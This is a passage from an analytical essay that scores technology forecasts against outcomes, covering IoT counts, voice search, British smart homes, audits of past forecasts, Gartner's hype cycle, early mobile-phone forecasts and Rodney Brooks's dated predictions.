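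How accurate Gartner's and IDC's forecasts were depends on whose device count is used. Ericsson and the mobile-industry body GSMA estimated that there were 12.4 and 13.1 billion IoT devices in 2020, respectively, according to 3G4G's *Are there 50 billion IoT devices yet?* (2021), but ABI Research's *Cellular IoT Devices Will Hit a Global Total of 5.7 Billion* (2020) gives 6.6 billion. IDC's forecast was more than four times ABI's figure. Nobody can count the devices directly. Firms typically add up several years of sales and subtract an estimate of what people have thrown away, IEEE Spectrum explains. Some also estimate how many devices never go online. An IHS Markit director guessed that owners connect perhaps half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars.

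Ericsson deserves credit for cutting its well-known forecast nearly in half, to 26 billion. Its executives approved the new figure only a day before publication, after what the company calls "intense discussions". But later forecasts aren't always more accurate. In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion IoT devices for 2025, which was almost exactly right. Two years later it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion, which was nearly 50 per cent too high.

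The world will probably reach 50 billion devices eventually. IoT Analytics now expects 39 billion IoT devices in 2030, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), and Ericsson forecasts 47.1 billion for 2031. Adding about 10 billion phones and computers would bring the total past 50 billion around 2030, ten years late, for a delay factor of about 2.

### Half of all searches

People were expected to run smart homes by voice, and for years marketers repeated that half of all internet searches would be by voice by 2020. The claim goes back to Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech* (2014), Ng predicts that half of all queries will be "on speech or images" in five years. About a tenth of Baidu's queries were by speech at the time. In another interview that month, quoted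 in Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search*, his forecast applied only if progress continued at its current rate.

By June 2016 the investor Mary Meeker had included the claim in her widely read annual report on the internet. Her version, given in Marketerium (2016), still mentions images but moves the date from September 2019 to 2020 and drops the condition. In November a marketer tweeted from a conference that "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020". The tweet, which the marketing agency Edit reproduced, left out images and credited a more authoritative source, the measurement firm comScore. When the search consultant Brodie Clark asked comScore about the figure, the firm replied that it had never published it and pointed to Ng. A page from the polling company YouGov nevertheless credited comScore, and KommandoTech's *41 Voice Search Statistics You Need to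 Hear in 2026* still lists the forecast in the future tense.

Voice probably accounted for about 13 per cent of searches in 2019, according to one estimate in ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* (2019). On that estimate, the popular forecast that half of searches would be by voice was almost four times too high. Ng's own version, which counted voice and image searches together, would be right only if another 37 per cent of searches used images, which seems very unlikely.

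ICS-digital also cites a survey by the software company Adobe in which 48 per cent of American adults said they used voice for web searches. This is the share of people who use voice search, while the 50 per cent forecast was for the share of searches, so the similar figures don't show that the forecast was accurate. If those 48 per cent spoke one search in ten, and everyone searched equally often, voice would account for about 5 per cent of searches.

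Buyers usually like to see what they are paying for, which was an extra obstacle to voice taking over shopping as some people had expected. In a survey reported by Netimperative, people said they would rather pay through a smart TV than through a smart speaker. But stated preferences are weak evidence. In the same survey, 17 per cent were interested in buying a smart speaker and 35 per cent in smart heating, yet the British public has since bought far more of the speakers.

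### What British homes contain now

In May 2025, 79 per cent of Britons owned at least one smart product, according to Aviva's *UK homes gear up for gadget boom* (2025). That is barely above Policy Expert's 76 per cent from six years earlier, although the two insurers may have counted different things. The figures for separate devices in YouGov's *In Britain's smart homes, a few devices dominate the market* are much lower:

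| Device | Share of Britons who own one |
|---|---|
| Smart meter | 39% |
| Voice-controlled speaker | 35% |
| Security camera | 18% |
| Thermostat | 14% |
| Lighting | 12% |
| Washing machine | 8% |
| Fridge | 3% |
| Dishwasher | 3% |

Energy suppliers usually install smart meters as part of a national programme, so the smart speaker is the most popular device that people choose for themselves. YouGov gives no figure for smart locks. Aviva's figure for security devices is higher, at 29 per cent, partly because it includes doorbells.

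If "mainstream" means a quarter of the population, smart speakers are mainstream in Britain, but smart thermostats and lights aren't. Homes whose devices work together must be rarer still. A house that adjusts its heating and lights together needs both to be smart, so at most 12 per cent of Britons can live in one. If people with smart lights were no more likely than others to own a smart thermostat, under 2 per cent would have both. The actual share with both is probably somewhere in between, since people who buy one gadget tend to buy others, but they may not have linked the two.

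### What slowed the connected home

People in the industry usually blame incompatible standards. Gartner predicted in 2014 that the market would remain "technically fragmented through 2020", which proved correct. A bulb from one company often wouldn't respond to another company's app, so every purchase risked tying the buyer to one brand. The big technology companies developed a common standard called Matter to fix this. Omdia's *Smart Home Market Dynamics Report 2021* (2021) warned that further delays would make smart homes less attractive to builders and landlords. Matter has since launched, but experts cited by YouGov say it still hasn't delivered the seamless experience companies promised.

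Only 13 per cent of Britons told YouGov that they worried about compatibility, fewer than mentioned price (35 per cent), losing functions when the internet fails (33 per cent), privacy (31 per cent) or hacking (28 per cent). Standards may still matter, because someone with a single speaker has nothing to connect it to and so has little reason to worry about compatibility. But the survey suggests that better standards would mainly help people who already own several devices, and that the rest have other reasons for not buying.

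Houses also change slowly. People keep a fridge or washing machine for many years and rarely replace one that works to get an internet connection. Fitting a smart thermostat or new light switches can mean paying an electrician. Builders could install smart devices in new homes, but Omdia puts American construction at just over a million homes a year, less than 1 per cent of the number already standing. A smart speaker needs only a socket and a Wi-Fi password, which helps explain why it spread fastest.

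Experts knew about most of these obstacles early on. When Pew Research Center (2012) asked 1,021 technology experts and critics whether the connected household would be "a model of efficiency" by 2020, 51 per cent chose the optimistic answer and 46 per cent the pessimistic one. Elon University, which ran the survey with Pew, reported that most of the detailed written answers were doubtful. Respondents mentioned the cost of refitting existing homes, and some expected people to resent having their consumption monitored.

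The biggest problem may be that many of the devices don't help much. Ordinary light switches already work well, and Gartner admitted in 2014 that remote-controlled switches and dimmers had been on sale for years but few people other than enthusiasts had bought them. Thermostats did better in Legal & General's November 2018 survey of 500 people. According to GearBrain's *Robotic vacuums are falling well short of buyer expectations*, only 4 per cent of owners found them less useful than expected, compared with 42 per cent for connected kettles. The samples for each device may have been small, but the difference makes sense because a thermostat can save money, whereas someone still has to fill a connected kettle.

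It is uncertain whether home automation even saves time and energy. Companies promote it as a way to save both, but researchers have little evidence about how households use it, according to Vrain, Bieser and Wilson in *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*. People also seem to prefer controlling devices by voice to having them run automatically. Mintel's *UK Future of Technology in the Home Market Report*, which uses data from 2026, finds that voice commands make devices simpler to control but that automated set-up "still struggles to gain traction".

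## Are these failures typical of technology forecasts?

Well-known failed forecasts, like those for headsets and self-driving cars, can't show how often technology forecasts go wrong in general. At least five studies have tested this more fairly by collecting a large set of old predictions and scoring them all. In four of them, fewer than half of the predictions came true. The fifth found an average score of about three-quarters, but it used an easier test.

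### How often forecasts come true

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), the oldest of the five, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts were at most slightly more accurate than other people, and knowing the particular field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. People were also worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself. Jesse Schell's predictions about VR followed the same pattern.

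In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" (1) to "What were they thinking?" (5). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 per cent passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for Open Philanthropy. Business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home were among the highest-rated. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

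Kahn and Wiener also indicated roughly how confident they were, which few forecasters do. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. That could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen, or only that they thought each one fairly likely. They were overconfident on either reading, but Muehlhauser favours the first because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought the first 100 were more likely than that, they must have given each one a chance above 83 per cent.

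The next two audits come from a single consultancy and use the 30 per cent rule for timing. Fye and colleagues scored about 300 technology forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that around 38 per cent of the forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of the longer ones did. Kott and Perconti then did their own audit.

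Mullins looked only at forecasts of ten years or more. The study used 16 reports, chosen by Open Philanthropy and published between 1964 and 2000, which contained 761 forecasts clear enough to assess. The team could establish what had happened in 435 cases and dropped 12 of those as outliers. That left 423 forecasts for the statistical analysis, of which 152 (36 per cent) succeeded.

Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements for accuracy, with 1 meaning entirely true. The average score was 0.76.

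| Audit | What it scored | Years ahead | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | At least 36 years had passed | Fulfilled or in the process | Under half |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Up to 10; 11 or more | Within 30% of the time allowed | 38–39%; 14% |
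| Mullins | 423 forecasts on many subjects | 10 or more | Within 30% of the time allowed | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–29 | Ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |

### How the test changes the score

The military forecasts did so well partly because the standard for success was lenient. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology if, by 2020, somebody in any developed country had qualified a working system in tests, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. They did not require that anyone had bought it. By that standard, a forecast of driverless taxis by 2020 would count as correct, because Waymo opened its service in Phoenix that October.

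They had a good reason for this choice. Armies often don't field a new weapon until they need it, so a lack of orders is weak evidence about whether the weapon works. But they also recommend readiness as the key measure in general, because measuring adoption "unduly conflates technology maturity with market and competitive conditions". Market conditions are a large part of what a forecaster has to get right when predicting how many people will buy a headset.

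The test was also generous about timing. It counted a forecast for 2020 as a success even if the technology arrived in 2001, whereas the 30 per cent rule would fail a forecast that far off. But the test was harsh on conditional forecasts. If an author had written that something was possible provided research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to a flat statement that it would be available, whereas Mullins leaves out forecasts worded as mere possibilities.

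They also report that 89 per cent of the statements pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. That test is too lenient to measure accuracy well. IDC's 2016 forecast of an AR boom would pass it, since companies are still spending heavily on AR.

Scores also depend on who judges the forecasts. Muehlhauser reports that Albright's eight experts differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had happened. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts, and least about ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The futurist Andy Hines tried to judge the same list strictly and found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred and another 25 per cent were close. Counting the near misses would raise the score to 74 per cent, almost the same as for the military forecasts.

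Forecasters who mark their own work tend to report better results. Hines had earlier rated forecasts by a group of futurists, including Hines, as about 67 per cent accurate, and says the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his own. Their forecasts may have been better than Kahn and Wiener's, but it is hard to know without outside judges.

### The audit of 30 per cent adoption

One audit does cover adoption. As Kott and Perconti describe it, Halal's *Forecasting the technology revolution* (2013) reports on TechCast, a long-running project that forecasts the year when a technology will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. Several annual checks found an average error of +3/−1 years for forecasts made ten years ahead. If the plus sign means that adoption came later than forecast, a three-year error over ten years is a delay factor of 1.3, far lower than the factor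 for most of the self-driving car forecasts.

However, TechCast apparently asked experts whether a technology had reached 30 per cent, instead of counting users. This could make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Many of the categories are probably loosely defined. Smart homes in Britain, for example, are well above or well below 30 per cent depending on the definition, and an expert who knows the forecast may lean towards the definition that makes it right. Experts also tend to know many early buyers, so they may overestimate how common a product is. And if the checks covered only technologies that the experts thought had arrived, they left out the worst failures.

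Sales records or household surveys would avoid most of these problems. They wouldn't define a smart home, but an auditor who used them would at least have to choose a definition and state it.

Kott and Perconti also cite a study with a clearer score but a much narrower subject, mental health care. In 1981 researchers drew up 18 scenarios and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked the predictions in 2011 and found that 13 of the 18, or 72 per cent, were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the forecasters probably had some skill. But the predictions did not concern consumer products or the 30 per cent threshold.

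### Are forecasts late as often as early?

Mullins found that long-term forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late. Fye and colleagues had found the same for technology forecasts alone. Nearly all the forecasts for headsets and self-driving cars erred in one direction, so either they are unusual or the audits measure something else.

Much of the difference comes from events that never happened. Mullins could calculate a timing error for only 236 of the 423 forecasts. The other 187 have no date, in most cases presumably because the event still hadn't occurred when the team checked. Suppose half of the 236 came late. Counting the 187 as late too gives

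(118 + 187) / 423 ≈ 72 per cent

so nearly three-quarters of the forecasts would have set the date too soon.

Judging forecasts only by the events that have dates can be misleading, as a survey of experts published in 1964 by the research organisation RAND shows. The survey supplied 60 of the 61 expert forecasts in Mullins. On average, the events that took place came about six years earlier than the experts had predicted, which makes the experts look too cautious. But only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts left after the outliers were removed are for events that have a date. The experts were too cautious about some technologies and far too hopeful about others, and the average reflects only the first kind of error.

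Nine of the 12 outliers that Mullins removed were events that happened decades before the predicted date, and five of those had already happened when the forecast was made. For instance, the RAND experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. The team suspected that it was misreading what the forecaster had meant in such cases.

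The subjects also differ, since only 128 of the 435 verified forecasts are about technology. Another 135 are about population and 91 about the economy, and the rest cover energy, natural resources and the environment. The sources include United Nations projections, two NASA studies and a climate assessment, but no market-research report on a consumer product. For many of these forecasts, a late outcome doesn't suggest too much enthusiasm for a product, as when a city reaches ten million people five years after the United Nations expected.

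The team couldn't verify the outcomes of 43 per cent of the assessable forecasts, either because it ran out of time or because it couldn't find good enough records. The success rate across the 761 would be 20 per cent if all of these forecasts failed and 63 per cent if they all succeeded. The true rate is probably nearer the middle, but the unverified forecasts may not be a random sample. Population forecasts can be checked against government counts, but nobody keeps a register of inventions that failed to appear, so failed technology forecasts may be harder to verify than successful ones. If so, the 37 per cent success rate for technology is too high.

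For these reasons, Mullins doesn't contradict the record for headsets and cars. The audit doesn't prove that forecasters in general are too optimistic, because the 72 per cent figure depends on treating every undated event as late. The consumer forecasts don't prove it either, since forecasts for wearables were too low about as often as too high. That is close to what Mullins and Fye found.

### The hype cycle

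People in the technology business often give another explanation for a missed forecast, that disappointment is a normal stage on the way to success. The idea comes from the hype cycle, a five-phase curve that Gartner has published every year since 1995. In the first phase, the "innovation trigger", a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product. Enthusiasm then rises to a "peak of inflated expectations" and falls into a "trough of disillusionment". After that, the technology climbs a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what it is good for, and reaches a "plateau of productivity" when it is in practical use.

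The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn devised the curve after noticing that new technologies got a burst of attention, faded and then reappeared a year or two later, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about blockchain, traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick observed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation is useful, and he wanted to help computer departments tell which innovations would last and which would not.

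Gartner's charts can, in principle, be scored. In the 2012 edition, according to SmartData Collective, each technology carries a label with the time it should take to reach the plateau, from under two years to more than ten. Gartner can also predict failure by marking a technology "obsolete before plateau". But the curve itself shows only the path of a success, and supporters of a struggling product can use it to argue that a recovery is coming. Gerard has often seen this done for blockchain.

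Michael Mullany, an investor, couldn't find a review of Gartner's old Hype Cycle charts, so he wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped talking about it, while "emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition seemed almost ready but took decades longer to mature. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions have fared "not that well". In a passage that Gerard quotes, Mullany writes that he came to believe "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thinks the cycle seems true because people remember the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest.

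The Economist extended this work with an analysis of Gartner's data in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, about half of them entered the trough, since four-tenths of a half is a fifth.

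Many of the other technologies succeeded without a crash. The Economist gives cloud computing, solar power and social media as examples. It also names technologies that have yet to recover after early excitement, such as carbon nanotubes and 3D printers, which were expected to be in every home. If VR is like the other technologies in Gartner's charts, the odds that it will recover from today's "VR winter" are a little under even.

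These figures are rough. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warned The Economist that the data are "vibe-based", since Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement. A technology that vanishes from the chart may have failed, but it may also have been renamed or become too ordinary to mention. Other technologies first appear partway along the curve. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment, without having been at the peak. He also argues that the vertical axis changes meaning along the curve, from how much people talk about a technology to how well it works for its users.

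Few academic studies have tested the model, and their results have been unfavorable. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) tracked 46 energy technologies through Gartner's charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them, including solar panels and tidal power, it compared Gartner's placement with the number of news articles and internet searches. Steinert and Leifer concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) searched Gartner's records for the cycle and found "incongruences". The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent.

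There is some evidence that attention can rise and fall in this way. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) shows that a simple model of how research gains attention can produce a similar curve, and that publications on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in screens, roughly fit it. But this tests how much scientists write about a technology, and attention to a product can follow the same curve whether or not people buy it. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) could still cite few systematic tests of the cycle using real-time data.

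### Horizon, method and field

Fye and colleagues found that distant forecasts are less accurate, as IDC's headset forecasts were, and Mullins's numbers suggest the same. Mullins reported no difference, with success rates of 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. But the 30 per cent rule gives longer forecasts a wider target, as much as nine years either way at thirty years. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12 per cent of the time at ten years and 32 per cent of the time at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as guessing, and the longest ones did only a little better than guessing.

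In both audits, forecasts based on measured trends did better than expert opinion. In Mullins, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for expert panels, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Computer models succeeded 38 per cent of the time, which isn't clearly worse than trends. The comparison between trends and experts is not like for like, because almost all the expert forecasts come from the RAND survey and most of the numerical trends come from two reports, one by NASA and one on urban population. RAND's experts were forecasting developments such as general immunisation against viruses and bacteria, which is harder than projecting the growth of cities. Fye's finding is stronger evidence here because that sample contained only technology forecasts.

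The two audits disagree about how well experts forecast. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods at predicting when. In Mullins, experts were worst at both, excluding a method with only eight forecasts. A third of the events they predicted have a date, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. One bad panel from 1964 might account for this.

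A forecast can contain numbers without being a trend analysis. IDC gave its headset forecasts to the nearest 100,000 units, but it predicted a boom instead of extending a flat trend. Forecasters of driverless taxis had no trend to extend in 2016.

The audits agree most closely that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Among the military forecasts, those about sensing, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, though they couldn't explain why. Albright, whom Kott and Perconti quote, suggested that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily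 better and cheaper for long enough that anyone could see the trend.

Steady improvement in computer chips benefited smartwatches and wireless earphones, but it didn't make consumer electronics easy to forecast. A headset also needs lenses and displays that are light enough to wear, and a driverless car has to deal with roadworks. Forecasters can't tell from better chips whether people will want a product.

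Judging by the audits, failure is normal for technology forecasts. The audits provide much less evidence on whether it is normal to be wrong by a factor of ten, because most of them mark each forecast right or wrong, or nearly so, and a forecast that just misses its window scores the same as a hopeless one. Mullins does measure errors in years, and the predicted events that did happen came about six years earlier or later than predicted, on average. None of the five audits gives a ratio of forecast sales to actual sales.

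None of them gives a separate score for consumer adoption either. Some of Kahn and Wiener's innovations were about use, such as "pervasive business use of computers", but most only had to exist to count as correct. Kott and Perconti say that Fye's team checked forecasts against adoption rates, but the results they quote don't separate adoption forecasts from other kinds. The audit of smart-home predictions by Legal & General counted a technology as a success even if hardly anyone owned it. TechCast's is the only one built around a stated level of adoption, and it seems to have relied on experts' impressions of whether that level had been reached.

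## When have forecasts been too low?

Some confident forecasts have been far too low. The best known, from the early 1980s, predicted about a hundredth of the actual number of American mobile phone subscribers in 2000, a bigger miss than any of IDC's headset forecasts. These cases show how a sceptic can go wrong, but, like famous overestimates, they can't show how common such errors are.

### 900,000 mobile phones

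Accounts differ on who forecast that the United States would have 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000. According to WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, the telephone company AT&T filed the figure with the Federal Communications Commission, where the businessman Craig McCaw came across it in 1981. Sisodia, a business professor, attributes the forecast to AT&T's Bell Labs, and *The Development of Cellular Phones* dates AT&T's forecast to 1983. Other accounts attribute it to the consultancy McKinsey. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* says McKinsey made the forecast for AT&T in 1980, while So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* says it was for the whole world.

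McKinsey could have prepared the figures that AT&T filed, but all these accounts are second-hand. The version that describes a worldwide forecast is probably garbled, since the others limit the figure to the United States. The same figure would also have been much further off as a worldwide forecast, because the mostly rich countries of the OECD had 293 million subscribers by June 1999, according to *Cellular Mobile Pricing Structures and Trends*.

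The American forecast was far too low. The United States had 86 million cellular subscribers at the end of 1999, according to the Clinton White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*, and 109 million in 2000, according to FCC figures in Time's *Shocker*. Gregson's *Cellular licenses* reports that the country passed one million in October 1987, so it reached the level forecast for 2000 about 13 years early.

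AT&T's own trial with 2,000 customers in Chicago led to a conventional estimate that 2 per cent of the population might subscribe, according to Davis in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*. That was about 4.6 million people at the time, five times the famous figure. By 2000 nearly 40 per cent of Americans subscribed, about 20 times the estimated share.

Davis's history casts doubt on the claim, made in both McKinsey versions, that the forecast persuaded AT&T to give up on mobile phones. AT&T spent decades asking regulators for radio frequencies, and the subsidiary it set up to run mobile networks across the country won the first licences. It lost that business in January 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke up the company and gave mobile service to the local phone companies. AT&T may still have fought less hard to keep the business because it expected so few customers.

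McCaw saw the same forecast as an opportunity. Although it was 100 times too low, it still justified buying licences, which then cost about $4.50 for each person living in the area. He borrowed heavily to buy them, using AT&T's data to persuade the banks. By 1989 his company was paying $350 a person for another firm's licences. In 1994 AT&T completed an $11.5 billion merger with his company to get back into the business.

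Motorola, where Marty Cooper had invented the handheld mobile phone, forecast no more accurately than AT&T. In 1980 it projected that ten large American markets would have 207,399 phones in 2000. Time compares this with the total for the whole country, which overstates the error. If the ten markets had a quarter of all American subscribers, the projection was about 130 times too low.

Forecasts made in the 1990s were much closer. RCR Wireless' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN’T* (1999) reports that analysts in 1993 expected 25 million American subscribers by 1997. Two years later, the research firm EMCI forecast 80 million users by 2000, according to RCR Wireless' *60 MILLION PLUS PEOPLE WILL SUBSCRIBE TO CELLULAR BY 2000, EMCI PREDICTS*. For Japan, the consultancy Arthur D. Little (1992) reported expectations of 8 million subscribers by 2000, but a single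 Japanese operator had 30.8 million in 1999, according to ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency.

| Who | When made | What exactly | Due | Outcome | Overshoot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 1980 | 207,399 phones in ten US markets | 2000 | Perhaps 27 million | About 0.008 |
| AT&T | By 1981 | 900,000 US subscribers | 2000 | 86 to 109 million | About 0.01 |
| Expectations reported by Arthur D. Little | 1992 | 8 million subscribers in Japan | 2000 | At least 30.8 million | At most 0.26 |
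| Analysts recalled by RCR Wireless | 1993 | 25 million US subscribers | 1997 | About 50 million | 0.5 |
| EMCI | 1995 | 80 million US users | 2000 | 86 to 109 million | 0.73 to 0.93 |

Short-range forecasts were good from the start. Davis describes a survey of 27 new mobile systems, which had 14 per cent more subscribers than forecast after six months. But small errors in the growth rate compound over longer periods. If a market grows 27 per cent a year faster than expected, it will be almost 100 times larger than forecast after 19 years.

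### Dismissals of the internet and the iPhone

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades, published "The Internet? Bah!" in Newsweek on 27 February 1995. He was responding to visionaries who expected telecommuting, multimedia classrooms and a shift of commerce "from offices and malls to networks and modems" (reproduced in Wondermark's *True Stuff*). Elon University notes that Stoll also attacked internet hype in a book that year, *Silicon Snake Oil*.

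Gizmodo's *The Internet?* quotes the best-known sentence of Stoll's article, which lists three things he said computers would never do. He also doubted that people would soon buy books and newspapers online, writing "Uh, sure" (Poynter, 2015).

The best-known dismissal of the iPhone came from the telecoms consultant John Strand, who called it "the Paris Hilton of mobile phones". *Is the iPhone really the Paris Hilton of mobile phones?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009) traces a headline with that phrase to December 2008. Strand also published a list of supposed myths about the phone, which Fortune's *The Paris Hilton of mobile phones makes a comeback* (2012) later called "laughably wrong".

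| Who | When made | What exactly | Due | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoll | February 1995 | People won't soon buy books online | 2000, if "soon" means within five years | Amazon opened in July 1995 | Wrong |
| Stoll | February 1995 | No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Never | Most Americans now get news online | Wrong for most readers |
| Stoll | February 1995 | No CD-ROM can replace a competent teacher | Never | None has | Right so far |
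| Stoll | February 1995 | No computer network will change how government works | Never | People file taxes online, but legislatures work much as before | Too vague |
| Strand | By 2012 | It is a myth that the iPhone has a large market share | None | Over 400 million owners by late 2014 | Not a forecast |

Some of the claims that Strand called "myths" were false, such as the claim that the iPhone was the first phone with a touchscreen. Stoll also had a point when he compared the internet to citizens band radio, with its harassment and anonymous threats. But a product can have most of the faults that its critics list and still spread, because buyers care more about what it does for them. Stoll later admitted that few of his mistakes had been "as public as my 1995 howler", according to Houston Press.

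### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks, the roboticist who doubted the industry's dates for self-driving cars, is a more careful sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He used three forms:

- "BY 2021" means that something will happen by that year.
- "NET 2021" means no earlier than that year.
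- "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050.

Some predictions combine a NET and a BY date to give a window.

Brooks (2020) colours forecasts green if they were accurate, red if they were too pessimistic and blue if they were too optimistic. He colours a "no earlier than" (NET) date green as soon as it arrives, if the event hasn't already happened. If the event still hasn't happened years later, he may recolour the date light blue. He later added a category, "hemming and hawing", for something that looks like the predicted achievement but secretly depends on people.

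In Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that the predictions held up "pretty well", though overall they were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the main items on cars and AI:

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops and limited hours in a major US city | NET 2021 | Not yet, because people help the cars remotely |
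| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Unlikely before then, with Waymo in five cities |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo "looks and feels like this", but people help it |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Far too optimistic, with the 2025 share under 8.5% |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
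| A conversational agent with long-term context, in wide use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Lab demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a vehicle into a house | NET 2025 | None yet |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Very slow progress |

Brooks was most surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, about which he had made no prediction. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by 2026, growth of about 38 per cent a year. He also expected something to follow deep learning but did not know it would be language models. At the end of 2017, with Bitcoin above $12,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200, which would have been far too low. He left that prediction out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency prices.

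Brooks's most overoptimistic predictions came from trusting companies too much. When he made his predictions, SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks doubled the time allowed and predicted a landing no earlier than 2026, which he now considers "way too optimistic".

### Why "no earlier than" is easier

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction comes true even if the event happens decades late or never happens, whereas a BY prediction comes true only if the event happens in time. Suppose that of ten promised products, two arrive within ten years, two arrive later and six never arrive. Someone who knows nothing about the products would be right twice by predicting that each will arrive within ten years, and eight times by predicting that each will arrive no earlier than ten years from now.

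Perhaps 72 per cent of the long-range forecasts in Mullins set the date too soon. If so, the answer "later than that" would have been right for the same share of them.

Brooks's record fits this pattern. Four of his spaceflight predictions have deadlines that fall by the end of 2026. Two came true on time, as a private company carried people on a suborbital flight by 2018 and SpaceX put people into orbit by 2021. But a second American company put people into orbit only in 2024, two years after his deadline, and by the start of 2025 he thought weekly suborbital flights by 2026 looked impossible. Events that he predicted would happen "no earlier than" a given date have rarely happened sooner.

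The NET dates are still useful when compared with what other people were expecting. In 2017, Brooks collected 20 predictions about driverless cars, mostly by executives. Eighteen were due by 2025, and he says none has come true. The industry was promising driverless cars within a few years, so "no earlier than 2032" was a bold claim that could easily have failed. Whether it did fail depends on how one reads it.

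### Does he mark his own work too kindly?

By the start of 2025, anyone in San Francisco could take a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. Brooks acknowledged that his prediction for 2032 looked to have come true eight years early, but he didn't count it. One objection is that he had predicted a driverless taxi service without mentioning remote help. He also introduced "hemming and hawing" only in 2025, after the service had arrived.

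He has several reasons for his reading. In January 2019, long before the San Francisco service, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". He also argues that companies promised cars that needed no human help, and that paying remote staff reduces the savings meant to make robotaxis cheap. Finally, Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house.

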